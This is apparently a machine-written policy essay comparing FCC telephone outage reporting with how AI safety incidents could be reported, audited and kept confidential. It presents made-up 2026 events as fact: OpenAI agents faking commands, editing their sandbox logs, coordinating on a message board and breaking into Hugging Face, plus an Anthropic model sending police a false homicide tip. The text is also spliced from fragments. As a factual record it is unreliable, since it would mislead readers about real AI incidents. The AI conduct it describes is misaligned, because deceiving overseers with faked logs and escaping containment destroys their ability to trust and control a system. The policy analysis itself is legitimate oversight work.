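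The logs also have to be reliable. In at least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, more than 7 percent, agents had faked commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed better ones. Some agents also edited the logs inside their own sandboxes. The transcripts OpenAI relied on were stored elsewhere, and the investigators saw no successful edits to them. A developer should keep its main log where agents can't write to it, and have the computer keep a separate record of the commands it runs. Comparing the two would expose faked commands.

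Developers should keep all this information, but they shouldn't have to send it all to the regulator. Transcripts can contain personal data and trade secrets, and few regulators could read millions of words about each incident. A better rule would require the developer to preserve the evidence as soon as it discovers an incident, file a short form and produce the logs if an investigator asks. The developer should also have to preserve a copy of the model. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock away the model behind the breach, but a regulator could require the company to let approved investigators test it under strict controls.

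### Who should investigate

Telephone companies investigate nearly all their own outages, and the FCC investigates exceptional ones such as AT&T's. This works fairly well because a company's engineers know its network and the company must swear to its final report.

AI developers have a similar advantage. OpenAI could examine its own infrastructure and training, which outsiders couldn't. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, and how OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026). But a developer that investigates itself has to judge its own decisions, which here included restarting the tests on July 7. It may be tempted to stop once it finds a technical fault, without asking whether managers should have waited.

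The METR investigation was more independent, but OpenAI still set many of its limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, although the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators took no payment, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

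CSET recommends an independent agency that could uncover information not available when a company files its report. The agency wouldn't need an invitation, so it could ask about training, safeguards and management without worrying that companies would shut it out next time. But it would have to hire people who understand frontier models and pay for a lot of computing. Employees might also speak less freely to officials than they did to METR, whose investigators talked with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

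An agency could not investigate every incident, and most wouldn't justify the cost. Developers should investigate routine failures themselves, as telephone companies do. An independent team should take over when the harm is severe, or when a model's behavior contributed to a serious escape and the developer can't explain it. Outsiders would find the developer's conclusions hardest to check in the second case.

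### A specimen form

A final report for an AI incident could follow the NORS pattern closely. It would keep the written account, the single root cause and the best practice field, and add a second checkbox for the model's behavior. The developer would mark each cause as confirmed, probable or unknown. Regulators would have to revise the menus as technology changed, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents may eventually fall under "other" if the list is written around today's methods. Regulators would also need an agreed list of best practices. The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 could be a starting point.

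The last column shows one way to complete the form for the Hugging Face breach, using the public findings.

| Field | What the developer enters | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Account of events | What the system did, in order, without explanations | Agents set up a message board, found passwords and broke into Hugging Face |
| Systems and agents | Model versions, tools, permissions, who delegated to whom | An internal research model (about 95 percent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 percent) |
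| Direct cause | One choice from a menu | Agents uploaded a malicious dataset: confirmed |
| Root cause | One choice from the same menu | Poor isolation between agents: probable |
| Contributing factors | All that apply | Impossible tasks, safety filters turned off, late detection |
| Did a missing or failed safeguard contribute? | Yes, no or unknown | Yes |
| Did the model's own behavior contribute? | Yes, no or unknown, and where the behavior came from | Yes; origin in training unknown |
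| Attempts to reproduce | Number of runs, and how often the behavior recurred | Outside investigators could not run the main model |
| Best practices | Those that would have prevented or limited the incident | A separate software store for each agent; live monitoring |
| Evidence | What the developer has kept, and known gaps | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board; earlier messages erased on July 6 |

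## Who may see the reports

A detailed account of a failure can help an attacker or a rival as well as a regulator. The FCC accepted this risk until 2004, when it closed outage reports to the public. Since then it has gradually given access to more government agencies, but not to outside researchers.

### The 2004 decision

Before 2004, anyone could read most outage reports, and researchers used them to study why telephone networks failed. The 2004 rewrite exempted all outage reports from routine disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records. The FCC was worried that attackers could use the reports to find weak points in a network and that competitors could use them to win customers. The agency would still share lessons from the reports, but without giving sensitive information to people with "hostile, or competitive, purposes".

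Because the same order first required wireless and satellite companies to report, the public has never had routine access to their reports.

The industry lost less than outside researchers did, because FCC staff continued to analyze the reports and give detailed guidance to the industry groups that write best practices. Researchers could no longer compare companies, check whether a fault returned after a promised repair, or test the FCC's own claims, such as its estimate that 40 percent fewer 911 calls were being lost after its work on the 2008 outages.

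When the FCC reviewed access to outage reports in 2021, one commenter asked it to include "advocates, researchers and the public" so that they could hold companies accountable. The FCC refused, saying this would defeat the purpose of confidentiality. Others argued that many reports contain nothing sensitive. The agency replied that nobody had offered a practical way to separate sensitive reports from harmless ones, and that many harmless reports could together reveal a pattern. The lack of a practical proposal is a weak argument, since the FCC admitted that it hadn't asked for comments on the question. The concern about patterns is stronger, but it could justify withholding almost anything.

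### The layers of access

The table shows who can see outage data under the 2021 order, apart from the FCC's own staff.

| Who | What they can see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | NORS and DIRS filings | May pass relevant information to other agencies |
| Approved federal, state, tribal and territorial agencies | Most filings about events at least partly in their area | Need to know, training, certification |
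| Local agencies | Whatever an approved agency passes on | Need to know, written promise of confidentiality |
| The public | Combined figures from at least four companies | Nobody can work out any one company's figures |

An agency has a need to know if its official duties make it directly responsible for emergency management or for supporting first responders. It must cite the law that gives it those duties. Verizon suggested this definition, which is narrower than the one the FCC had proposed. The FCC expected fire and police departments, emergency managers and state utility commissions to qualify.

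Each approved agency normally gets up to five user accounts, each for a named employee, and can ask for more if it shows a reasonable need. These employees must complete security training before they first log in and every year afterwards. They can read reports but not change them, and the FCC records who opens which report. The agency must certify that it will keep the information confidential, and it loses access if it misuses the information. According to the FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022), exported copies remain confidential too.

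The order also limits what agencies may do with the reports. Agencies can use them to respond to an emergency or study trends in public safety, but not for consumer protection, merger reviews or contract disputes. A state that found evidence in NORS that a company had misled its customers couldn't use the report against the company. The FCC thought such uses might lead companies to pad their reports.

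State open records laws could have undermined these limits. If each state applied its own law, a journalist could request a report from the state with the weakest protection. An approved agency must therefore tell the FCC about any such request within 14 days and follow the FCC's decision.

Companies asked the FCC to withhold several kinds of information from the agencies, including root causes and equipment types. The FCC refused, but agreed not to share reports of simplex events, in which a line has lost its backup path but still works. It reasoned that these reports help with studying trends but aren't immediately relevant in an emergency. An AI regulator should probably share the equivalent reports, because a failed containment layer may be the only warning before an agent reaches someone else's systems.

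Adding these layers to an existing system was costly. The form had to let companies select several states, so that each agency would see only outages in its area. The FCC estimated that 1,000 companies would each spend 40 hours on the change, at $80 an hour, for a total of $3.2 million. Reports filed before September 30, 2022 remain closed to the new agencies because companies had filed them expecting confidentiality, and because the FCC would have had to modify tens of thousands of them to sort them by state. An AI regulator could avoid this problem if, from the start, it recorded the affected places and let developers know who may read their reports.

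### Combined figures for the public

Approved agencies may publish combined outage figures only if the data come from at least four companies. Suppose only two companies serve an area and a state announces that 50,000 users have lost service. A company with 20,000 of those users can work out that its rival has the other 30,000. Even four companies may be too few if one of them accounts for 47,000 of the 50,000 users. The state can't publish that total because it nearly reveals the largest company's figure.

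The California Public Utilities Commission objected that many areas have only two major wireline companies, so the public there might learn nothing about a wireline outage. The FCC replied that officials could still see the reports, and that the danger to the companies outweighed the benefit to the public. It also rejected one commenter's proposed compromise, which would have let officials, researchers and public interest groups see the data for these areas under a protective order that legally barred them from disclosing it.

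The FCC does publish its own accounts of exceptional outages, as it did after AT&T's in 2024. It also sometimes asks the public for evidence, as it did two weeks after a Verizon outage on January 14, 2026, that lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers. The FCC's notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information on Effects of January 2026 Verizon Outage* (2026), cited media reports that many phones had gone into "SOS mode". The FCC could learn from Verizon's filings how many users the outage might have reached, but customers and emergency services know more about how it affected them.

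### Attempts to make access easier

Almost three years after the system opened, the FCC reported that only 22 agencies had obtained direct access. At the usual limit of five accounts each, that is about 110 people nationwide. The FCC understood that several emergency management agencies had declined to take part because the requirements were too burdensome, and it worried that emergency managers were using the data too little.

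In 2025 the FCC asked whether to drop the security training, yearly recertification and regular password changes. It also asked whether some DIRS data could be public. Researchers could then look for problems at particular companies, and customers could compare networks. In 2004 the FCC had worried about rivals using outage data, but in 2025 it suggested that openness would increase competition. Both effects are possible, since information that embarrasses a company can also help customers choose.

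The FCC's *Third Report and Order*, adopted in May 2026, focused on making DIRS reports easier for companies to file. It still describes these reports as presumptively confidential.

The order's new reporting duty for emergency workers' networks fills one gap in what government agencies can learn. Agencies had often asked the FCC about the condition of one such network, FirstNet, which AT&T runs. AT&T argued that FirstNet's customers could already check its status online. The FCC answered that other agencies couldn't see that information, though they might need to reach FirstNet's users during a disaster. AI developers could similarly argue that they already warn their business customers, but those warnings wouldn't reach other developers or the people an AI agent might harm.

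### The dispute over openness

Telephone companies have generally accepted sharing reports with officials but asked for tighter limits. Verizon wanted the FCC to presume that two agencies per state were enough. T-Mobile wanted only the FCC to publish combined figures, because agencies unfamiliar with the data might misread them and confuse the public. The FCC rejected both proposals. It expected the agencies to learn to use the data, and thought some would need to inform the public more than once a day.

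Massachusetts said that direct state access to the reports would have given residents and local officials timely information about a recent telephone outage. It said this would also have spared companies from answering the same questions from several agencies.

Many states collect their own reports. CenturyLink counted about 34 states with outage reporting requirements that mostly differed from the FCC's, and argued that states with access to NORS didn't need their own requirements. T-Mobile asked the FCC to override the state rules for wireless companies. The FCC declined, partly because it hadn't asked for comments on the issue. So a company may still have to report the same outage to several governments under different rules.

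Some members of Congress want more public information. Bills in earlier Congresses would have required the FCC to publish a preliminary report after activating DIRS, giving the number and duration of broadband, VoIP and mobile outages. None passed. The Congressional Research Service lists two similar bills in the current Congress, S. 725 (the Enhancing First Response Act) and H.R. 5200 (the Emergency Reporting Act).

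Public figures of this kind would be especially useful for broadband, which the ordinary outage rules don't cover. But the data might be incomplete, because in May 2026 the FCC made it voluntary for most companies to tell DIRS how many broadband users they serve and how many have lost service. Congress might have to require companies to collect the figures and the FCC to publish them.

### Confidentiality in the AI laws

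California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may send the reports it receives to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 has no equivalent of the FCC's account limits and training, so the office is freer to share reports quickly, but developers know less about who will read them.

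From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's new office for frontier AI must report annually too.

The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, including from incident reports about general-purpose models. National authorities that learn of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately notify the European Commission. If the incident involves fundamental rights, they must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish a summary of each incident.

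Developers do have to publish some safety information. In California, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the EU code of practice asks developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to address systemic risks. These documents mostly describe how a company plans to manage risk, so they are a poor substitute for incident reports.

Anonymized annual reports work better for telephone outages than for frontier AI incidents, because so few companies train frontier models. If California received three incident reports in a year, each from a different developer, it could not publish combined figures under the FCC's four-company rule. If it described each incident without names, readers could probably still identify some of the developers. For example, readers would recognize OpenAI in an account of agents escaping from a hacking test in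 July 2026. California's first annual report may not include that breach, because state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

### Network maps and model weaknesses

The FCC's concern about attackers applies to AI, but the secrets are different. A telephone report might show that two supposedly separate cables run through the same tunnel. An attacker has to go to the tunnel to exploit this. The information can stay dangerous for months because the company may need that long to move a cable. Other telephone companies can learn the lesson about separate routes without knowing where the tunnel is.

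An AI incident report might contain instructions that make a model ignore its safeguards. Thousands of people could copy them within hours and use them from anywhere. Keeping the report secret helps protect the first developer, but the same instructions might also work on another company's model, and other developers may need the exact details to test their own systems.

Suppose four other developers have the same weakness, and each needs three days to fix it. If the regulator warns them the day after the first report, they can all be safe by day 4. If it waits for a final report on day 30 and warns them the next day, they remain exposed until day 34. The FCC's method of analyzing trends and then advising industry groups would probably take longer.

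AI regulators therefore also need a way to warn other developers confidentially, which the FCC's access rules don't provide. The software industry already does something similar. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately and publishes it after they have had time to fix it. A regulator could pass on the technical details of an incident within a day, leaving out the name, training methods and business plans of the developer that reported it.

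Some details of AI incidents can also be published sooner. A developer that runs its own model can fix a weakness for everyone at once, and may then be able to publish the details safely. With open-weight models, people may keep using old copies indefinitely, so a regulator might publish a general warning and keep the instructions for exploiting the weakness confidential for much longer.

### Whether secrecy makes companies more candid

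Companies may write less, or choose their words more carefully, if they expect the public to read their reports. The FCC argued in 2021 that weaker confidentiality protection would discourage "robust and fulsome" reports. It also thought that ending the presumption of confidentiality would make companies less willing to publish outage information voluntarily, which Verizon and others had begun to do.

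The argument is plausible, but the FCC offered little evidence for it. Telephone companies filed about 200 reports a year when most were public, and researchers found them useful. This shows that a mandatory system can work without secrecy, though the companies might have written more in private. The METR investigators were cautious about what they published because they feared putting off other companies, which gives some support to the FCC's view.

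Candid confidential reports also do the public little good if nobody publishes the lessons. The public learned about the AI incidents of 2026 from developers, companies that AI agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators. The reporting laws contributed little, partly because they didn't clearly cover the most important incidents, so 2026 isn't a fair test of confidential reporting. But even if California had received a report on the Hugging Face breach, its law wouldn't have required anyone to tell the public promptly.

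Publicity helped in that case because it prompted other developers to find similar incidents of their own. It also let outside researchers question whether the laws' definitions made sense, which they couldn't have done with an anonymous entry in an annual total.

These disclosures don't show that companies will always speak openly. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the breach quiet because Hugging Face had already announced it, and nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. Regulators can reduce the conflict between candor and public disclosure by collecting both a confidential technical report and a short public summary. Legal protection for companies that report could also make them more candid.

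### What should be public

AI regulators could copy the FCC's immediate sharing with security officials, its access logs and its limits on resharing reports. They should be more careful about copying its long application process, since only 22 agencies completed it in almost three years. One short application, accepted by several regulators, would probably be enough. Agencies should also be able to use the reports to enforce safety and consumer protection rules, unless a law deliberately protects the company from that use.

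Researchers should have their own layer of access. A regulator could let approved researchers read technical reports under a protective order and publish their findings after a security check. The FCC rejected a similar idea for telephones, but the case is stronger for AI because outsiders have already found important problems that developers missed.

For a serious AI incident, the regulator should publish a named summary by default, soon after the final report. It could include:

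- the developer and the model
- the dates on which the incident began and the developer discovered it
- what happened and who suffered harm
- the kind of safeguard that failed
- whether the developer has fixed the problem

The summary should leave out personal data, working attack instructions and details of weaknesses that developers haven't fixed. Victims should be able to ask the regulator to withhold their names. Minor near misses could appear only in combined figures, so developers don't face publicity for each one.

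A developer that wants to withhold more should have to explain why. California already has a similar rule for safety frameworks. Developers must describe and justify what they remove from the published version, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. For incident summaries, a regulator could also set an expiry date for each exemption, perhaps 90 days for a weakness that the developer can fix. When an exemption expired, the developer would have to reapply to keep the information secret.

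## Getting companies to report

A company has less to lose by filing a report if it expects the report to stay confidential, but it can still save itself trouble by not filing. In 2004 the FCC had to decide whether to rely on voluntary reporting or make it mandatory.

### The industry's voluntary scheme

The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body, proposed a voluntary scheme called the Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative. The Department of Homeland Security, which needed the data, told the FCC it could accept a voluntary scheme if there was persuasive evidence of "an absolute commitment from all carriers" in the relevant parts of the industry. Those carriers would have to take part fully and supply complete, accurate information on time.

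The FCC found no evidence that every company would join, or that those that joined would report fully and promptly. It concluded that mandatory reporting was "the only reliable way" to collect the information.

Homeland Security had set a very demanding condition. If 20 companies decide independently whether to join a voluntary scheme, and each has a 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is only 12 percent. The companies that stay out probably won't be typical, since those with unreliable networks have the most to hide. Participation had been patchy in earlier trials of voluntary reporting, so the FCC had good reason to expect the same from a new scheme, although ATIS could fairly have complained that nobody can prove in advance that a new scheme will work.

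A voluntary agreement is easier to reach in frontier AI because fewer companies have to agree. With six companies, the same calculation gives a 53 percent chance that all of them join. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But signing meets only half of Homeland Security's condition, because the companies also have to report the incidents that embarrass them. An accord among six American companies also doesn't bind foreign developers or people who run open-weight models.

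### Federal requests and proposals

State and EU laws already require AI developers to report some incidents, but the US federal government has so far relied mostly on requests. In October 2026, Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, as Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to immediately report any incident and repair the damage. Later that month, according to Hoefer, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

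*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority, so a developer that ignored the warning wouldn't be breaking a reporting law, though it might lose goodwill or government business.

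The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month is explicitly voluntary. Three of its ten practices deal with reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. It also advises developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

Congress has considered a bill that is closer to the FCC's rules. House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the Hugging Face breach. As introduced, the bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, it would require a report of stolen model weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. An agent's escape from a sandbox would probably count as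 loss of control, though the bill isn't explicit about this.

The July version would have overridden the state reporting laws. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The article also covers two rival proposals, and none of the three had become law by early December.

### How the FCC enforces its rules

When a company reports an outage late or not at all, the FCC usually investigates and then negotiates a settlement. The company pays a penalty and agrees to a compliance plan.

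| Company | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile (2015) | $17.5 million | Two linked 911 outages in August 2014 lasted about three hours in total and affected nearly all of its 50 million customers. It did not promptly warn every affected 911 center. |
| Charter (2024) | $15 million | It missed reporting or warning deadlines for three unplanned outages and hundreds of planned maintenance events in 2023. |
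| AT&T (2024) | $950,000 | A 911 outage in parts of four states in August 2023 lasted 74 minutes. More than 400 emergency calls failed, and AT&T was late to warn 911 centers. |

The Charter case is the most relevant to reporting because the company's main offense was missing deadlines. In one outage, it failed to warn more than a thousand 911 centers in time. Outages from planned maintenance are worth reporting even if they seem routine, because customers still lose service.

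T-Mobile and AT&T paid partly because emergency calls had failed, so their penalties don't show how much the FCC would fine a company for a late notice alone. The penalties were also small for companies this large. Charter's $15 million penalty was less than 0.03 percent of its annual revenue of about $55 billion. Bad publicity and years of supervision under a compliance plan may well have worried the company more.

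### Penalties under the AI laws

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, as Merken and Scarcella report. The table compares this with the maximum penalties in New York and the EU.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No announced fine for a missing incident report |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
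| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Investigation of OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach |

California's SB 53 requires both large and small companies that train frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. This gap is odd because a small developer may have fewer people watching its agents.

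The EU's maximum penalty is 3 percent of annual turnover, so it grows with the company. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, it is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million maximum is 0.002 percent of turnover. But a high maximum doesn't help a regulator that can't show the company had to report. California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, so no penalty would have applied, whatever the maximum.

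### Incidents without outside witnesses

Telephone companies also have reason to report because other people usually notice a large outage. Customers complain when their calls fail. Staff at a 911 center may notice that the phones have gone quiet, and other carriers find that they can't connect calls to the failed network. In the 2011 Maryland failure, the company didn't report that about 10,000 emergency calls had been lost, but the FCC found out anyway. Some failures, such as a line losing its backup path, are easier to hide.

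Many AI incidents resemble the lost backup path. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, or an agent leaves its sandbox but attacks nobody, perhaps only a few employees will ever know.

Even the people affected by an AI incident may not recognize it as one. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Until then, the police apparently didn't know that an AI model had sent the tip, and they criticized the delay.

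The less likely a hidden incident is to be discovered, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident will cost it $20 million in lost business and legal trouble. If a hidden incident is almost certain to come out, a fine slightly above $20 million makes reporting the less expensive choice. If the chance is only 1 in 10, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Real companies don't decide by this calculation alone, and a failed cover-up can cost far more than the fine. Still, a maximum fine of $1 million is too low to deter a company that expects not to be caught.

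Outsiders discover some AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella report that after the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers identified more incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. But the researchers could examine only what the agents had done on other people's systems, so regulators need witnesses inside AI companies, or at least closer to them.

### Protection for employees

An engineer who reads an agent's logs may be the only person outside management who knows that something went wrong. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous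 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, and might exclude a network engineer who happened to notice an escape. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations. But if an incident isn't legally reportable, a company that doesn't disclose it may not have broken any law.

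The FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness when it was introduced. It would have let members of the public, including employees, send the government confidential reports, but it didn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, that protected workers across the industry. Restoring those provisions would be a simple improvement.

Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases. Under California's $1 million maximum fine, the same share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade someone to risk a career at a frontier AI company. Rewards could also encourage employees to wait until a problem is serious enough to bring a large fine, so a regulator should pay only for prompt reports.

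### Reports from victims and cloud companies

Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. A rule requiring victims to report would give a regulator information that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. The United States is preparing such a rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. In September 2026 the White House's cyber director said officials had taken care to fit the final rules into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

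The rules cover critical infrastructure, so they may not apply to every company an AI agent attacks. Officials seem aware that they are missing information. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. However, a victim may not know that AI was involved. Companies could instead report what they can observe, such as the addresses the attack came from, how many actions it involved and how fast they happened. Hugging Face counted thousands of actions within a few hours, which a person could hardly have produced.

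Reports from victims would also help a regulator estimate how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins by AI agents in a year, victims report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Victims reported half of the developers' cases. If they also reported half of all cases, there were about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different break-ins, so about 10 went unreported.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the other list. Severe break-ins are probably more likely to appear on both, so the true number of missing cases would be higher than 10. The method also can't count incidents without an outside victim, because they could appear only on the developers' list.

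Cloud companies could provide a third list. They can see when a customer's computers suddenly contact thousands of outside addresses, though usually not why. Requiring them to inspect customers' work would raise serious privacy problems, but they could report unusual traffic without reading its contents. A sensible rule would require the cloud company to alert the developer first, then the regulator if the developer didn't respond within a day or two.

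Officials haven't settled how to divide these responsibilities. A NIST workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users among the subjects for future work.

### Audits

An auditor can look for incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to work with independent auditors.

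An auditor is more likely to find unreported incidents if it can search a developer's records instead of only sampling them at random. Suppose a developer has 10,000 internal security tickets, 20 of which describe incidents it should have reported. An auditor who reads 200 tickets at random has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the auditor can narrow the search to 500 tickets about agents exceeding their permissions, and all 20 are among them, reading 100 of those at random gives a 99 percent chance. A good audit therefore needs access to the developer's search tools as well as its files. Even with that access, the auditor would miss any incident that nobody had recorded.

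Auditors may also be reluctant to upset a company that hires and pays them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have required annual audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest. It would also have required a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry. But it gave the Commerce Department no power to demand documents about an incident, so officials would have had trouble checking a report they doubted.

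California also relies on outside checks. Under SB 53, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies then verify the results. This arrangement depends mostly on trust if the evaluators aren't capable, and Singer and colleagues think the state will have to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems.

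The SAFE AI Act, one of the rival federal proposals, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice an escape on the day it happened, which a yearly auditor couldn't do. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their views, and the government would need enough experts.

### Legal protection for early reports

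A developer's incident report can become evidence against it, so its lawyers have good reason to advise delay. Regulators can counter this by fining companies that don't report and by offering a safe harbor, a rule that limits a company's legal liability if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting early and honestly.

The federal government is moving toward safe harbors for companies that report cyberattacks. In November the Super Intelligence Force argued that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated, and recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, 2026, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*). A White House memo reported in December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and eases liability for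 companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). The government worries that it knows too little about the threats, and it could soon know less if an important information-sharing law expires (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

The task force's recommendation is for companies affected by attacks, so it isn't clear that it would help a developer whose own agent had attacked someone. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach under such a policy, Hugging Face would have had a much better claim to protection than OpenAI. The Justice Department has told companies that it will investigate and prosecute AI misconduct under existing laws, although it does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the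 department expects companies to detect problems quickly and fix them.

The main objection to safe harbors is that they can protect negligence. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, someone may reasonably ask whether OpenAI's managers should have restarted the tests so soon. If a report gave OpenAI full immunity, nobody could pursue that question in court, and Hugging Face might have to bear its own losses. A company might also take more risks if it knew a prompt report would excuse them.

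Aviation has used a compromise for decades. A US pilot who breaks a rule can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it generally won't suspend the pilot's license or impose a fine. This protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The FAA also normally can't use the report itself as evidence, but it can use anything it learns in other ways.

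An AI safe harbor could work similarly. It would bar the regulator from using a developer's prompt report against it, but logs, emails and witnesses would still be available as evidence. It wouldn't cover developers that acted recklessly, hid evidence or ignored an earlier warning about the same fault. Victims could still claim compensation. Developers might want more protection, but reporting early would no longer make their legal position much worse.

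A pilot's mistake is usually a small, separate event, but a developer's may come from a decision that saved the company millions of dollars. The exception for recklessness would therefore matter more for AI, and courts would probably have to settle disputes over it. Waiving the regulator's fine also does little to encourage reports in California, where the maximum is $1 million. A large developer would benefit much more if its report couldn't be quoted in private lawsuits.

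### Separate systems for learning and punishment

Safe harbors try to reduce a conflict between two goals of incident reporting: helping people learn from failures and holding companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that one system could in principle serve both goals but rarely does, because the goals often require opposite designs. For example, people won't learn much from a regulator's voluntary system if fear of fines keeps others from using it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with a single goal. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, similarly argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to the public purposes they serve.

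For AI, this suggests a mandatory system for serious incidents and a voluntary one for everything else. A regulator with the power to fine companies should run the mandatory system, which needs a clear threshold because it would be unfair to fine a company for missing a vague one. The voluntary system can accept vague worries about a model, since nobody is penalized for leaving them out, and an organization that doesn't punish anyone should run it. Aviation already divides the work this way. NASA runs the confidential reporting system for pilots and removes their names before the FAA sees the reports.

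AI incident reporting may also need more than one voluntary channel. In aviation, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. An AI reporting system could have separate forms for engineers, contractors, cloud companies and the businesses that use a model.

Voluntary reporting can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, even though airlines and airports don't have to report them. This is some evidence against the FCC's view that only a mandatory system is reliable. But an AI developer has much more to lose by admitting that its agents escaped than an airline does by reporting a bird strike, so a voluntary system probably couldn't replace mandatory reports of serious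 incidents.

FCC staff study outage reports to improve reliability, while enforcement lawyers at the same agency pursue companies that report late and sometimes those that failed to deliver 911 calls. Companies still report, probably in part because the FCC would hear about most large outages anyway. AI developers can keep more incidents to themselves, so separating the study of reports from enforcement is more important for them.

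The United States already has possible hosts for the voluntary system. Hoefer notes that the October guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST sets standards and doesn't fine AI developers, so it could fill the role NASA has in aviation. But voluntary guidance can't keep a report from reaching prosecutors or a court. For developers to report candidly without legal risk, Congress would have to limit how other agencies and private plaintiffs could use the reports.

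## What regulators do with the reports

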